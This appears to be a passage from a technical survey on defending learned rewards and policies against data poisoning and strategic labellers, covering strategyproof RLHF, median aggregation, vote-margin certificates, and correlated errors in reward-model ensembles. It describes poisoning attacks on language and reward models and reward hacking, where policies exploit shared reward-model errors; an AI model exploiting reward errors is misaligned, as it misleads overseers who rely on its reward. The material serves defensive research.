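The median picks the fourth option, which no member ranks first. A pairwise majority vote also picks it, by two to one against each other option. This may be a sensible compromise, because every member ranks it second and its mean reward is only slightly lower than the others'. But both rules would still pick it if its reward were 0.01 instead of 0.3, even though each other option's mean reward would then be more than 30 times as high.

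*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable when a group judges several connected questions. Except in simple problems, no rule can give consistent answers for every possible set of judgements while also treating all members alike, treating the questions even-handedly and giving nobody a reason to misreport. Averaging can reward misreporting. The median doesn't, but its answers to different questions may contradict one another.

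### Contributors who misreport for their own benefit

The most developed version of a median over learned rewards comes from preference learning. Preference learning followed by training a policy on the learned reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the case where each of $m$ labellers wants something different and may misreport their preferences to get it. They judge a policy by its social welfare, the average of its returns under the labellers' true rewards. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeller can ever do better by misreporting.

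They show that existing methods fail this test with as few as two labellers and two actions. Each reward is a weighted sum of two features. Action A has feature values (0.5, 0.5) and action B has (0.75, 0). The first labeller's true weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1).

If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises the total return picks A, worth 1 in total, over B, worth 0.75. The first labeller then gets 0.5. If that labeller instead reports weights of (1, −1), the two labellers' weights add up to (1, 0), so the method picks B and the first labeller gets 0.75. Scaling all the reported weights to the same length wouldn't prevent this, because B would still score higher than A, by 0.53 to 0.5.

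A maximin method has the same weakness. Suppose the second labeller's weights are (0.5, 0.5). If the labellers report honestly, the worst-case return is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the method picks A. The same lie by the first labeller lowers A's worst case to 0, so the method picks B.

The damage can be much larger. In another example, all the labellers except one care only about the same feature, and each gives it a small weight. The remaining labeller reports the largest weight allowed on a feature that nobody cares about. The method that maximises the total then switches to a policy whose true welfare is almost zero. Scaling the weights to the same length would defeat this attack if there were several honest labellers, because one person could not outweigh them all.

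Labellers can manipulate these methods partly because they can misstate the strength of their preferences by varying how consistently they choose one response over another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if labellers always make the same choice between two given responses and can misreport only which one they prefer, RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each issue.

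#### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF algorithm achieves at most $1/m$ of the best possible welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which a strategyproof voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates must be a dictatorship, where one voter always gets their first choice.

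Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite policy, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others. They share a second choice, worth nearly 1 to everyone. The second choice has a total value of almost 10, while a dictator's favourite has a total of about 1. An algorithm that did better than the dictator's favourite in every such case would amount to a strategyproof voting rule without a dictator, which the theorem rules out. Choosing policies at random doesn't avoid the bound.

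#### A pessimistic median

Their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gets better results by restricting the problem. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the reward that makes a labeller's reported choices most probable. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate a separate reward function for each labeller.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, a region that probably contains the reward the labeller reported.
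3. Pick one reward from each region and take their coordinate-wise median. Consider every median that can arise in this way.
4. Score each policy by its lowest return under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

In symbols, the chosen policy is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta_1 \in C_1, \ldots, \theta_m \in C_m} \operatorname{med}(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_m)^\top \mu_\pi,$$

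where $C_i$ is labeller $i$'s confidence set and $\mu_\pi$ holds the policy's feature expectations. The median limits the influence of each labeller, and the pessimism covers the error in estimating the rewards. This is safer than taking the minimum over the labellers themselves, because a single hostile labeller has no veto.

The main assumption is that the feature expectations that policies can achieve form a box, so the agent can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight. A labeller who wants more of a feature gains nothing by reporting a negative weight, and exaggerating a positive one doesn't change the sign of the median. If the algorithm knew the reported rewards exactly, reporting honestly would always be a best strategy.

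This assumption fails in the grid beside the cliff, because the agent can't save moves without entering the cliff. The best route depends on the relative size of the two weights, and a labeller could gain by exaggerating one of them. The assumption also fails in the examples behind the $1/m$ bound, where choosing one policy means giving up the features of the others, so the algorithm can do better than the bound without contradicting it.

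With $n$ comparisons per labeller and $d$ features, a labeller's gain from lying is at most proportional to

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(m/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure, and $\kappa_i$ measures how well the labeller's comparisons cover the features of every possible policy. It is large when they leave out behaviour that some policy might produce. Demonstrations may do badly on this measure, because honest experts seldom show what happens in a hazard.

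If everyone reports honestly, the loss in welfare is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(m/\delta)}{m}} + m\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labellers' data cover the best policy. The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average of the labellers' rewards, and shrinks as more labellers take part. The second reflects the error in estimating each reward. The same bound holds if labellers lie only in ways that can never hurt them. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results from single decisions to comparisons of whole trajectories, but only for rewards that are linear in the features.

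In an ensemble for IRL, the honest members would normally estimate the same reward, so the first term would disappear. The second term would grow as the designer split a fixed dataset among more members. Moving from five members to 20 quadruples $m$ and leaves each member with a quarter of the data, which doubles the square root. Ignoring the logarithm, the upper bound on the loss becomes about eight times as large, though the actual loss may grow more slowly.

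### Saboteurs

A strategic labeller wants a high return under their own reward and will lie only if it helps, whereas a saboteur wants everyone else to have a low return. Strategyproofness removes the strategic labeller's reason to lie, but a saboteur may not need to lie, because someone who really wants the agent to enter the hazard can report that preference truthfully.

The welfare guarantee also counts the saboteur's wishes. Suppose two of ten labellers are saboteurs, and a policy lowers each honest labeller's welfare by one point and raises each saboteur's by one. Average welfare falls by only 0.6 points, although every honest labeller loses a full point. A designer defending against malicious demonstrations would want to measure only the honest labellers' loss.

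Strategyproofness still helps the designer test the median against the worst attack. Under the box assumption, and with exact estimates, a saboteur can do no more harm than by reporting the opposite sign for every feature that honest people agree on, so the designer doesn't need to search for more elaborate lies. When there are several saboteurs, the median's breakdown point limits the damage, rather than its strategyproofness.

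A rule can also resist saboteurs without being strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no minority can move the geometric median arbitrarily far, but there is no fixed limit on how much closer one voter can bring it to their target by misreporting. In their simplest example, misreporting brings the median closer by a factor of nearly 1.15.

Self-interested contributors and saboteurs can do more harm together than separately. With clean weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, two saboteurs can push the median down to 0.7. If the contributor with the 0.7 weight understates the danger to get a faster route and reports 0.1, the saboteurs can push the median down to 0.1.

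## Turning the consensus into a policy with a guarantee

The designer can apply the consensus rule to the members' rewards and train one policy on the result. Alternatively, the designer can train a policy on each member's reward and have the policies vote on every action. The choice affects the amount of computation needed and what the designer can prove about the agent.

With 25 members, a combined reward needs one more planning run, while voting needs 25 policies. MaxEnt IRL reduces this difference because it already produces a policy for each member while learning the rewards. The designer would need another 25 planning runs only if the agent moved to a new environment.

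Voting takes more computation once the agent is running, because every policy has to choose an action at each step. In a small grid this only means looking up 25 table entries, but large neural networks are slower. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, a single small language model responded in 0.3 seconds, while 500 of them running in turn on one processor took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but would need far more hardware.

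Voting, by contrast, doesn't require the members' rewards to be comparable. But votes can split when several actions are about equally good. For example, clean members that agree about the cliff may disagree about whether to go up or right first.

### The vote-margin certificate

Levine and Feizi proved their certificate for classifiers, but the proof works equally well for votes on actions:

1. Inserting or deleting one demonstration changes only one part, because the hash function assigns each demonstration independently of the others.
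2. Training is repeatable, so a member whose part stays the same casts the same vote. One change therefore alters at most one vote, and $k$ changes alter at most $k$.
3. In the worst case, every altered vote moves from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's total falls from $V_1$ to $V_1 - k$, and the runner-up's rises from $V_2$ to $V_2 + k$.
4. The winner stays ahead if $V_1 - k > V_2 + k$, which for whole numbers means

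$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

Every other action starts with no more votes than the runner-up, so it can't overtake the winner either.

Suppose 25 members split 19 to 6. The margin is 13, which certifies the action for $k = 6$. Six changed votes could reduce the result to 13 to 12, and a seventh could reverse it. A unanimous vote certifies $k = 12$, the maximum for 25 members. If the vote splits 13, 6 and 6 between three actions, the margin of 7 certifies only $k = 3$, although the winner has a majority.

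The designer can calculate the certificate without the clean data because the argument works in both directions. If at most six insertions or deletions separate the clean data from the data the designer has, the observed margin of 13 proves that an ensemble trained on the clean data would choose the same action.

### Agreement with the clean ensemble is not correctness

That ensemble may itself be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that answers "negative" whatever its training data. No attack can change its answers, so it can be certified against any attack budget, but it is wrong about every positive case. Similarly, if none of the demonstrations show a hazard, all 25 members may vote to walk into it.

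Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, that a prediction is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the data. Their learner considers every rule that fits all but that share, and guarantees a prediction only where these rules agree. In IRL, a designer who has 100 demonstrations and wants to tolerate up to five corrupted ones could consider every reward function that explains at least 95. If the true reward explains all the clean demonstrations, it is among these candidates, so an action that is best under every candidate is also best under the true reward.

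This argument requires the true reward to be on the list of possible rewards and to explain every honest run. Real demonstrators make mistakes, and Balcan and colleagues prove a weaker result for noisy data. Their learner can be wrong only where every rule with a low error rate is also wrong. They also prove that no learner can guarantee much more, because where the low-error rules disagree, the attacker can hide which one is true.

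### An interval for the median score

A similar certificate applies to scores. Suppose each of 25 members scores a route and the designer takes the median, which is the 13th smallest score. If up to four members are contaminated, the median without contamination would lie between the 9th and 17th smallest observed scores.

The upper limit holds because at least 17 observed scores are no higher than the 17th. Clean data would change at most four of them, so at least 13 clean scores are no higher than that value. The clean median is the 13th smallest clean score, so it can't be higher either. The same argument from the other end gives the lower limit. For any odd number of members, the limits are $k$ places on either side of the middle.

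Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, prove this rule for models that predict a number. They show that it is a form of the vote-margin certificate in which each member votes on whether the answer is above a threshold. Here, 17 members put the score at or below the upper limit and up to 8 put it above, so the margin is at least 9, as $k = 4$ requires.

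The mean has a similar interval only if the designer caps the scores. If scores must lie between $-1$ and $1$, four of 25 members can shift the mean by at most $4 \times 2/25 = 0.32$.

With these intervals, the designer can certify one route as better than another only if the two routes' intervals don't overlap. If the safe route's interval runs from 2.2 to 3.1 and the straight route's from −30 to 1.5, the safe route must have the higher clean median. If the straight route's interval reached 2.5 instead, either route could have the higher clean median.

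Overlap can also arise when members agree about which route is better but disagree about the general level of the scores. The designer can then calculate the difference between the two routes' scores for each member and take the median of those differences. If at least 17 members prefer the safe route, the clean median difference is positive, because 17 votes to 8 is again a margin of 9.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods, like EnsembleCert, can account for how many changes each member withstands. These methods could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the test predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupted, and up to 30% when 4% was corrupted.

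#### Certifying a route planned on the median reward

If the designer trains one policy on the median reward, each transition has its own interval, and the certificate must also cover the planning. In a deterministic environment where no route repeats a transition, planning once more is enough. The designer gives every transition on the chosen route the lowest reward in its interval, gives every other transition the highest, and plans again. If the chosen route is still the best, it is the best under any rewards within the intervals, including the clean medians.

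Small uncertainties add up along a route. Suppose the median rewards in the grid beside the cliff equal the true ones, and each interval extends 0.5 points either way. The safe route earns at least $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$ and the straight route at most $-35 + 2.5 = -32.5$, so the safe route is better even in the worst case. But if the grid has a third row, a nine-move detour through it earns only 2 points less than the safe route. These two routes differ in 12 moves, which could shift the comparison by 6 points, so the check fails. This failure is harmless because neither route touches the cliff.

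The check applies to an exact planner. A neural network trained by trial and error may not find the best policy, and a small change in the reward may lead it to a different one. How easily this happens also depends on the task's features, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found for reward poisoning.

### From one action to a whole run

The vote-margin certificate covers one state at a time. Suppose the votes certify $k = 6$ on every square of the safe route except the one where the agent should turn, which has only $k = 1$. Two malicious demonstrations might change the action on that square and send the agent off the route. The certificates for the rest of the route would then be useless, because the agent would be in other states with different vote margins.

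In a deterministic environment, certifying every state on the path certifies the whole run. The same first action leads to the same second state, where the certificate guarantees the same second action, and so on. The run withstands as many changes as its weakest state does.

In a stochastic environment, the same actions can lead to different states, so the designer has to certify every state that the agent could reach. On a grid where each move might slip sideways, for example, this includes the squares the agent could slip into and everywhere it could go from there.

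When some reachable states are uncertified, the designer can still put an upper limit on the possible loss. The observed ensemble and the clean one behave identically until the agent enters one of these states. If that happens in 1% of runs and returns span 100 points, their average returns differ by at most one point.

The members can also avoid the problem by voting once, before the run starts, on a short list of complete policies. A 19-to-6 vote then certifies the choice of policy for $k = 6$, even in a stochastic environment, because no later vote depends on where the agent ends up. The designer has to draw up the list without using the demonstrations, and the agent can't do better than the best policy on it.

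### Certificates for offline reinforcement learning

In 2022, *COPA* applied vote certificates to policies learned from logged runs. It split the runs into up to 50 parts and tested three learning algorithms in three environments: the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, and a driving task called Highway.

The method must handle bottleneck states, where the vote is close and a wrong action can do a lot of harm, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. One remedy is to add up the votes from the last few states. This improved the certificates in Freeway, where a good action usually stays good from one moment to the next. In Breakout and Highway, where it often doesn't, counting only the current state's votes often gave better certificates.

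*COPA* also shows how to calculate a guaranteed minimum total reward for a run. At each state, a search finds the actions an attacker could cause with $K$ changes. Suppose 12 of 25 policies vote to move right, eight to move up and five to step down into the cliff. With $K = 3$, the attacker can switch three votes from "right" to "up", which then wins by 11 votes to 9. Switching them to "down" gives it only 8 votes, so it still loses to "right" with 9. The search therefore follows both the move right and the move up, and repeats the calculation in each new state. The lowest total reward on any branch is the guaranteed minimum.

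The search works only in deterministic environments, and the tree of possible runs grows exponentially. According to *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), this limited *COPA* to the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout. In IRL, a designer could use the per-state certificates directly, since they depend only on votes. Calculating the minimum reward would require the true reward, which the designer lacks.

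#### Adding noise instead of splitting the data

Liu and colleagues remove the restriction to deterministic environments by using differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether a given record was in a dataset. Their training algorithm adds random noise to each update, so changing a few logged runs can only slightly alter the probability of learning any particular policy. They train 50 policies this way, each with different noise, and combine them by voting.

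The method gives one guarantee for single actions and another for the average return. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, a policy $\tilde\pi$ trained on poisoned data satisfies

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - b\delta\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained on clean data. The privacy parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the attacker's changes can affect the outcome of training. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, the poisoned policy keeps at least 61% of the clean return. The bound concerns the average over all runs, so it doesn't require certifying each state, and it also holds for continuous actions.

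The noise lowers performance. The table gives results for the same learning algorithm, with 50 policies in each ensemble and 50 parts for *COPA*.

| Game | Method | Average return without an attack | Changed runs withstood, average over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Private training, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Private training, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
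| Breakout | *COPA* | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Private training, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Private training, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

Without noise, the average returns were 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout. At similar returns, private training withstood nearly six times as many changes as *COPA* in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout.

Liu and colleagues also report a much larger gap in Freeway, where their method guaranteed at least half of the original return with 7.17% of the runs poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. These percentages are hard to compare because the *COPA* figure applies to individual runs, not to the average return. It also presumably refers to a larger log, since Liu and colleagues' Freeway log contains 976 runs, and 0.008% of that is less than one run.

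A privacy guarantee still holds after any later computation, so if a designer learns a combined reward privately and trains one policy on it, the guarantee would also cover that policy. However, the noise added for privacy has to mask the influence of each demonstration, and with only 100 demonstrations it might also mask much of what the honest ones have in common.

### Certificates for generated text

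A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token therefore holds only if the first nine stay the same, just as a certificate for a later state holds only if the agent reaches that state. A whole passage is certified against only as many changes as its least robust token.

The 2026 text-generation paper distinguishes stability, meaning the output stays exactly the same, from validity, meaning an attacker can't cause a specified harmful output. In cleaning advice, for example, a different opening word hardly matters, but a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia does.

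The paper's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many changes an attacker needs to make a particular token win. The attack that needs the fewest changes moves votes to the target, first from the leader until it is level with the next option, then from both. In the 12–8–5 vote beside the cliff, the margin of 4 certifies the move to the right for only $k = 1$. Making "down" win takes four changes, so the certificate against stepping off the cliff holds for $k = 3$.

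In one experiment, the researchers split a set of preference data into 20 parts and trained a language model on each. They took the less safe response in each comparison as the harmful text. The results for the smallest of three models, with one billion parameters, were:

| | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token certified to stay the same | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Average length certified to stay the same, in tokens | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
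| First token certified not to become the harmful one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Average length before the harmful text becomes possible, in tokens | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

Validity was easier to certify, but it covers only the harmful outputs on the designer's list, which might omit a differently worded recommendation to mix the same chemicals. Listing forbidden actions is easier in a grid, where there are only a few ways to enter the cliff. These budgets are all far below the 10% poisoning in the same paper's attack experiment.

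A second experiment certified which external tool a model would call. The researchers split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a small model on each part. The median certificate guaranteed the same choice despite up to 249 changes to the training data, about 0.5% of the examples and almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model, but a wrong choice can have as strong a certificate as a right one. Retraining only the last three layers made responses up to 5.9 times faster, but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

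The paper also includes collective certificates for attackers who must sustain their effect over a whole conversation. Because these attackers have to spread their budget over many prompts, the share of first tokens certified against nine changes rose from 54.8% to 99%. This doesn't help when the attacker needs to succeed only once, as with an agent beside a cliff.

### When the margin is too small

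A designer can have the agent act only when the vote margin is at least $2k + 1$, and otherwise stop or ask a person. Every action it takes then has a certificate, but an attacker can still make it stop. Balcan and colleagues note that an attacker who can't cause a confident mistake may still be able to cause low confidence on chosen inputs.

Suppose the clean members split 19 to 6 and the agent requires a margin of 13. One malicious demonstration can reduce the vote to 18 to 7, a margin of 11, and the agent stops. To make sure $k$ changes can't stop it, the clean margin must be at least $4k + 1$. For $k = 6$ this is 25, so all 25 clean members would have to agree.

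Long runs are likely to be interrupted even without an attacker. If each step has an independent 5% chance of falling below the required margin, 40% of ten-step runs and 92% of 50-step runs will be interrupted at least once. In the preference experiment, certifying the first token against nine changes required all 20 models to agree. An ensemble that answered only when they all agreed would have refused 54% of the prompts with the one-billion-parameter model and 90% with Gemma2-2B, another of the three models. If a person had to answer so many requests, much of the benefit of automation would be lost.

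*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the same problem in consensus sampling, a method for groups of generative models of which most are assumed to be safe. The method draws a response from one of the models at random and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}},$$

where $s$ is the number of safe models and the probabilities are those that the models assign to the response. If no response passes within a set number of draws, the method abstains. With five models and $s = 3$, a response that all five consider equally likely always passes, and one that only two of them could produce never does. If two malicious models assign zero probability to a response that the three safe models consider equally likely, its chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 56%. Abstention becomes more common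 once unsafe models are no longer a minority.

The paper proposes a variant that never abstains. After too many failed draws, it picks one of the rejected responses, even though it may be risky. For an agent, the designer could instead specify a fallback action in advance, without using the demonstrations. Standing still might be safe beside a cliff, but if a car stopped in motorway traffic whenever the ensemble's members disagreed, an attacker could cause harm by making them disagree.

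## Failures that remain when most members are clean

An ensemble can produce a bad policy even when the attacker stays within the budget, has no false identities and contaminates only a few of 25 members. This can happen if most clean members were trained without evidence about a hazard, if the clean members disagree with each other, or if they all make the same mistake. An agent that maximises the combined reward may also find and exploit errors too rare for the designer to notice.

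### Too few members know about the hazard

Suppose the designer splits 100 demonstrations into 25 parts of four, and only five demonstrations go near a patch of ice, which they avoid with a short detour. At most five members can learn anything about the ice, and with random assignment the average is 4.7, because two of the five demonstrations sometimes fall in the same part. The other members have seen only that demonstrators prefer short routes, so they will probably favour the straight route across the ice. If five members are informed and the other 20 favour the straight route, the ensemble votes 20 to 5 to cross, even with no attacker.

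The vote-margin certificate does not detect this failure. A margin of 15 certifies the action for $k = 7$, so correcting the mistake would take at least eight changes to the demonstrations. A median reward has the same problem. If the informed members learn a reward of −10 for stepping on the ice and the others learn 0, the median is 0. The mean is −2, which keeps some of the evidence but gives an attacker more influence. A single learner trained on all 100 demonstrations could use all five detours, so splitting the data causes part of the problem.

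Low coverage is a better warning sign than dissenting votes, because five dissenting votes out of 25 can look like ordinary noise. To measure coverage, the designer can count how many parts of the demonstration data include a visit to each state the agent is likely to reach, or to a similar state.

The designer can also have members abstain where they lack evidence. The five informed members then vote 5 to 0 for the detour. But a margin of 5 certifies only $k = 2$, so near the ice the ensemble withstands two malicious parts, compared with 12 for a unanimous vote of 25. The certificate holds only if each member decides whether to abstain from its own part alone.

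An attacker who contaminates three of the five informed members wins by 3 to 2. A malicious run in one of the other 20 parts does less damage, because it turns an abstention into a vote and reduces the margin by one instead of two, so the attacker would need six such parts to win. An unpredictable hash helps because most malicious runs would land in uninformed parts.

Larger parts make each member more likely to see an example of the detour. With five parts of 20, there is a 92% chance that at least three of the five members have one, but the ensemble then withstands only two malicious demonstrations. Collecting more examples is better where possible. If the designer reserves one slot in each of the 25 parts for a run that starts near the ice, every member can learn about the ice. This works only for hazards the designer already knows about.

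Thin coverage can make a learned reward inaccurate even without splitting the data. In a small experiment in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on comparisons from a perfect annotator. Each of the eight prompts had eight possible responses, and the data compared the right response with only two of the seven wrong ones. Both the learned reward and the policy trained on it were far from optimal, which Yan and colleagues attribute to insufficient coverage and disturbances in training.

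They then trained three more reward models from different random starting points. A new policy maximised a weighted sum of its return under the original model (40%) and its lowest return under the other three (60%). This policy was optimal. The method relies on the models making different predictions where data is missing, and taking the minimum would still let a contaminated member lower a good policy's score.

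*A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) studies a related method, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels and random noise is added to the vote counts to protect privacy. The noise overturns close votes more easily than clear ones, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be greater for some groups of people than for others. Larger ensembles reduced this difference, but very large ones could lose accuracy. Tran and colleagues believe this is because each model has less data. A poisoning attack would similarly overturn the closest votes first.

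### Clean members disagree

Suppose 21 clean members split 12 to 9 in favour of the safe route. Four contaminated members can reverse the result by voting for the straight route, which then wins 13 to 12. Clean members make up 84% of the ensemble, but the attacker only needs enough votes to exceed their margin of three. If the clean members had been unanimous, the safe route would have won 21 to 4.

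The designer can see from a 13-to-12 margin that the result is fragile. The vote can't certify the action against even one changed vote, because that would reverse the result. However, the designer can't tell from the vote which route the clean members preferred. A median score has the same weakness. It stays within the range of the clean members' scores, but that range is wide when they disagree.

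Honest disagreement can exceed the malicious share of the data. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with domain experts only about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%. Those annotators were judging comparisons, so the rate for demonstrations could differ.

#### Demonstrators with similar goals

Averaging works reasonably well if the demonstrators want nearly the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher's reward weights are the true weights plus random noise,

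$$w_i = w^* + \eta_i.$$

Each teacher acts optimally under their own reward weights, and the learner observes one run from each. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that algorithms that match the average features of these runs, such as MaxEnt IRL, earn nearly the same true return as copying a randomly chosen teacher on each run. Under further conditions on the noise in the teachers' weights, this return is close to the best possible.

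The gap that remains under the guarantee can grow in proportion to the number of features, and adding more teachers does not eliminate it. The proof also requires many teachers. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of one point of return and 95% confidence, it needs about 80,000. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows why more teachers don't always help. Suppose there are three routes, with two features each:

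| Route | Features | Reward under true weights (1, 1) | Reward under noisy weights (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| C | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Route A is best under the true reward, but noise in a teacher's weights can lead that teacher to take route B. At some level of noise, even an unlimited number of honest teachers would split evenly among the three routes, and a learner that matched their average would earn 0.67 instead of 1. Averaging the teachers' weights would give the right answer, but the learner sees only their routes. Noothigattu and colleagues extend this construction to show that two true rewards with different best routes can produce identical data, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

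Giving each member more demonstrations makes the members agree more often, but it also leaves fewer votes. Suppose 60% of demonstrators take the safe route and 40% take the straight one, and each member favours the route that most of its demonstrations take. With 105 demonstrations, the typical results are:

| Demonstrations per part | Members | Chance that a member favours the safe route | Typical vote | Changes withstood |
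|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 60% | 63 to 42 | 10 |
| 5 | 21 | 68% | 14 to 7 | 3 |
| 21 | 5 | 83% | 4 to 1 | 1 |

Small parts therefore give stronger certificates when the demonstrators are noisy and every run covers the choice, but larger parts are needed when few runs cover it.

#### Demonstrators with different goals

It is a mistake to treat disagreement between groups that want different things as random noise. Suppose a route planner learns from the routes of 100 pedestrians. Seventy take the stairs, and 30, who use wheelchairs, take the ramp. If the designer splits the routes at random into 20 sets of five and trains one member on each, about 17 members will score the stairs higher and three the ramp, so the planner will send everyone up the stairs.

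The defence is working as designed. It treats the 30 wheelchair users just as it would treat an attacker with 30% of the data, because voting can't distinguish a legitimate minority from a malicious one. Keeping similar people's runs together doesn't solve the problem, because even if six parts contained only wheelchair users, the stairs would still win by 14 votes to 6.

Separate clusters among the members' rewards suggest different goals, since random noise would usually scatter the rewards around a single centre. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that when people's rewards differ too much, a single aggregate policy may not represent coherent behaviour. They cite earlier work that clusters runs by intention and treats each cluster as coming from a separate policy. For the pedestrians, this could produce one planner for people who can use stairs and another for people who can't.

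Clustering can also help an attacker, whose demonstrations may form a cluster of their own. The designer then needs outside information, such as interviews with the contributors, to decide which clusters should get a policy.

### All the members make the same mistake

Members trained on separate demonstrations usually still share something, such as a feature list, a simulator, a pretrained model or a data filter. For example, if the feature list leaves out ice, no member can learn to avoid it. If detours around ice are rare and a filter discards unusual runs, every member may lose the evidence about ice.

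Averaging is much more effective when errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble's average converges towards the true reward when the members are independent draws around it. If errors are correlated, the benefit soon runs out. Suppose $m$ members have errors of the same typical size and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them. Their mean is then only as accurate as the mean of

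$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent members. With 25 members and a correlation of 0.4, this is about 2.4. Adding more members could never raise it above 2.5. In tests of language-model judges, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimates that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged the logical relationship between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

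Kohli had nine general-purpose models classify text as judges. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right almost 100% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates closed at most 11% of the gap across four datasets, even with access to the correct answers. Because the judges were classifying text, these figures don't predict the correlation between rewards learned from demonstrations, but they show that a unanimous vote can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

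#### Reward models with a common origin

The best-known study of this problem in learned rewards is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one with five different seeds to produce five reward models. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles of five that shared the same pretraining.

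In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a post and a reward model chose the best. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't.

Pretraining the members separately did not remove errors that they all shared. For example, after training against an ensemble, a language-model assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Similarly, summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and lost numerical details when it rewarded factual accuracy.

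More recent work traces some shared biases to the pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. It took about 100,000 comparisons to substantially reduce this gap, and Qwen-based reward models trained on that many still differed from the other two.

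Splitting the data among members could make it harder to correct a bias inherited from their common starting model. If each member needed 100,000 comparisons to overcome the bias, an ensemble of 20 would need two million. With less data, all 20 members could keep the bias, and their vote would make it look like a well-supported conclusion.

A shared component also lets an attacker bypass the certificate, which assumes that each malicious demonstration affects only one member. A poisoned pretrained model would affect them all. The certificate covers only a limited number of malicious demonstrations, so the designer has to protect shared components separately.

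#### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement between members reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose all 25 members score the route across the ice at 2. The scores would be the same whether the route is really worth 2 or is worth −8 and every member overrates it by 10 points. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that, without further assumptions, no calculation on the members' scores alone can detect a shared error.

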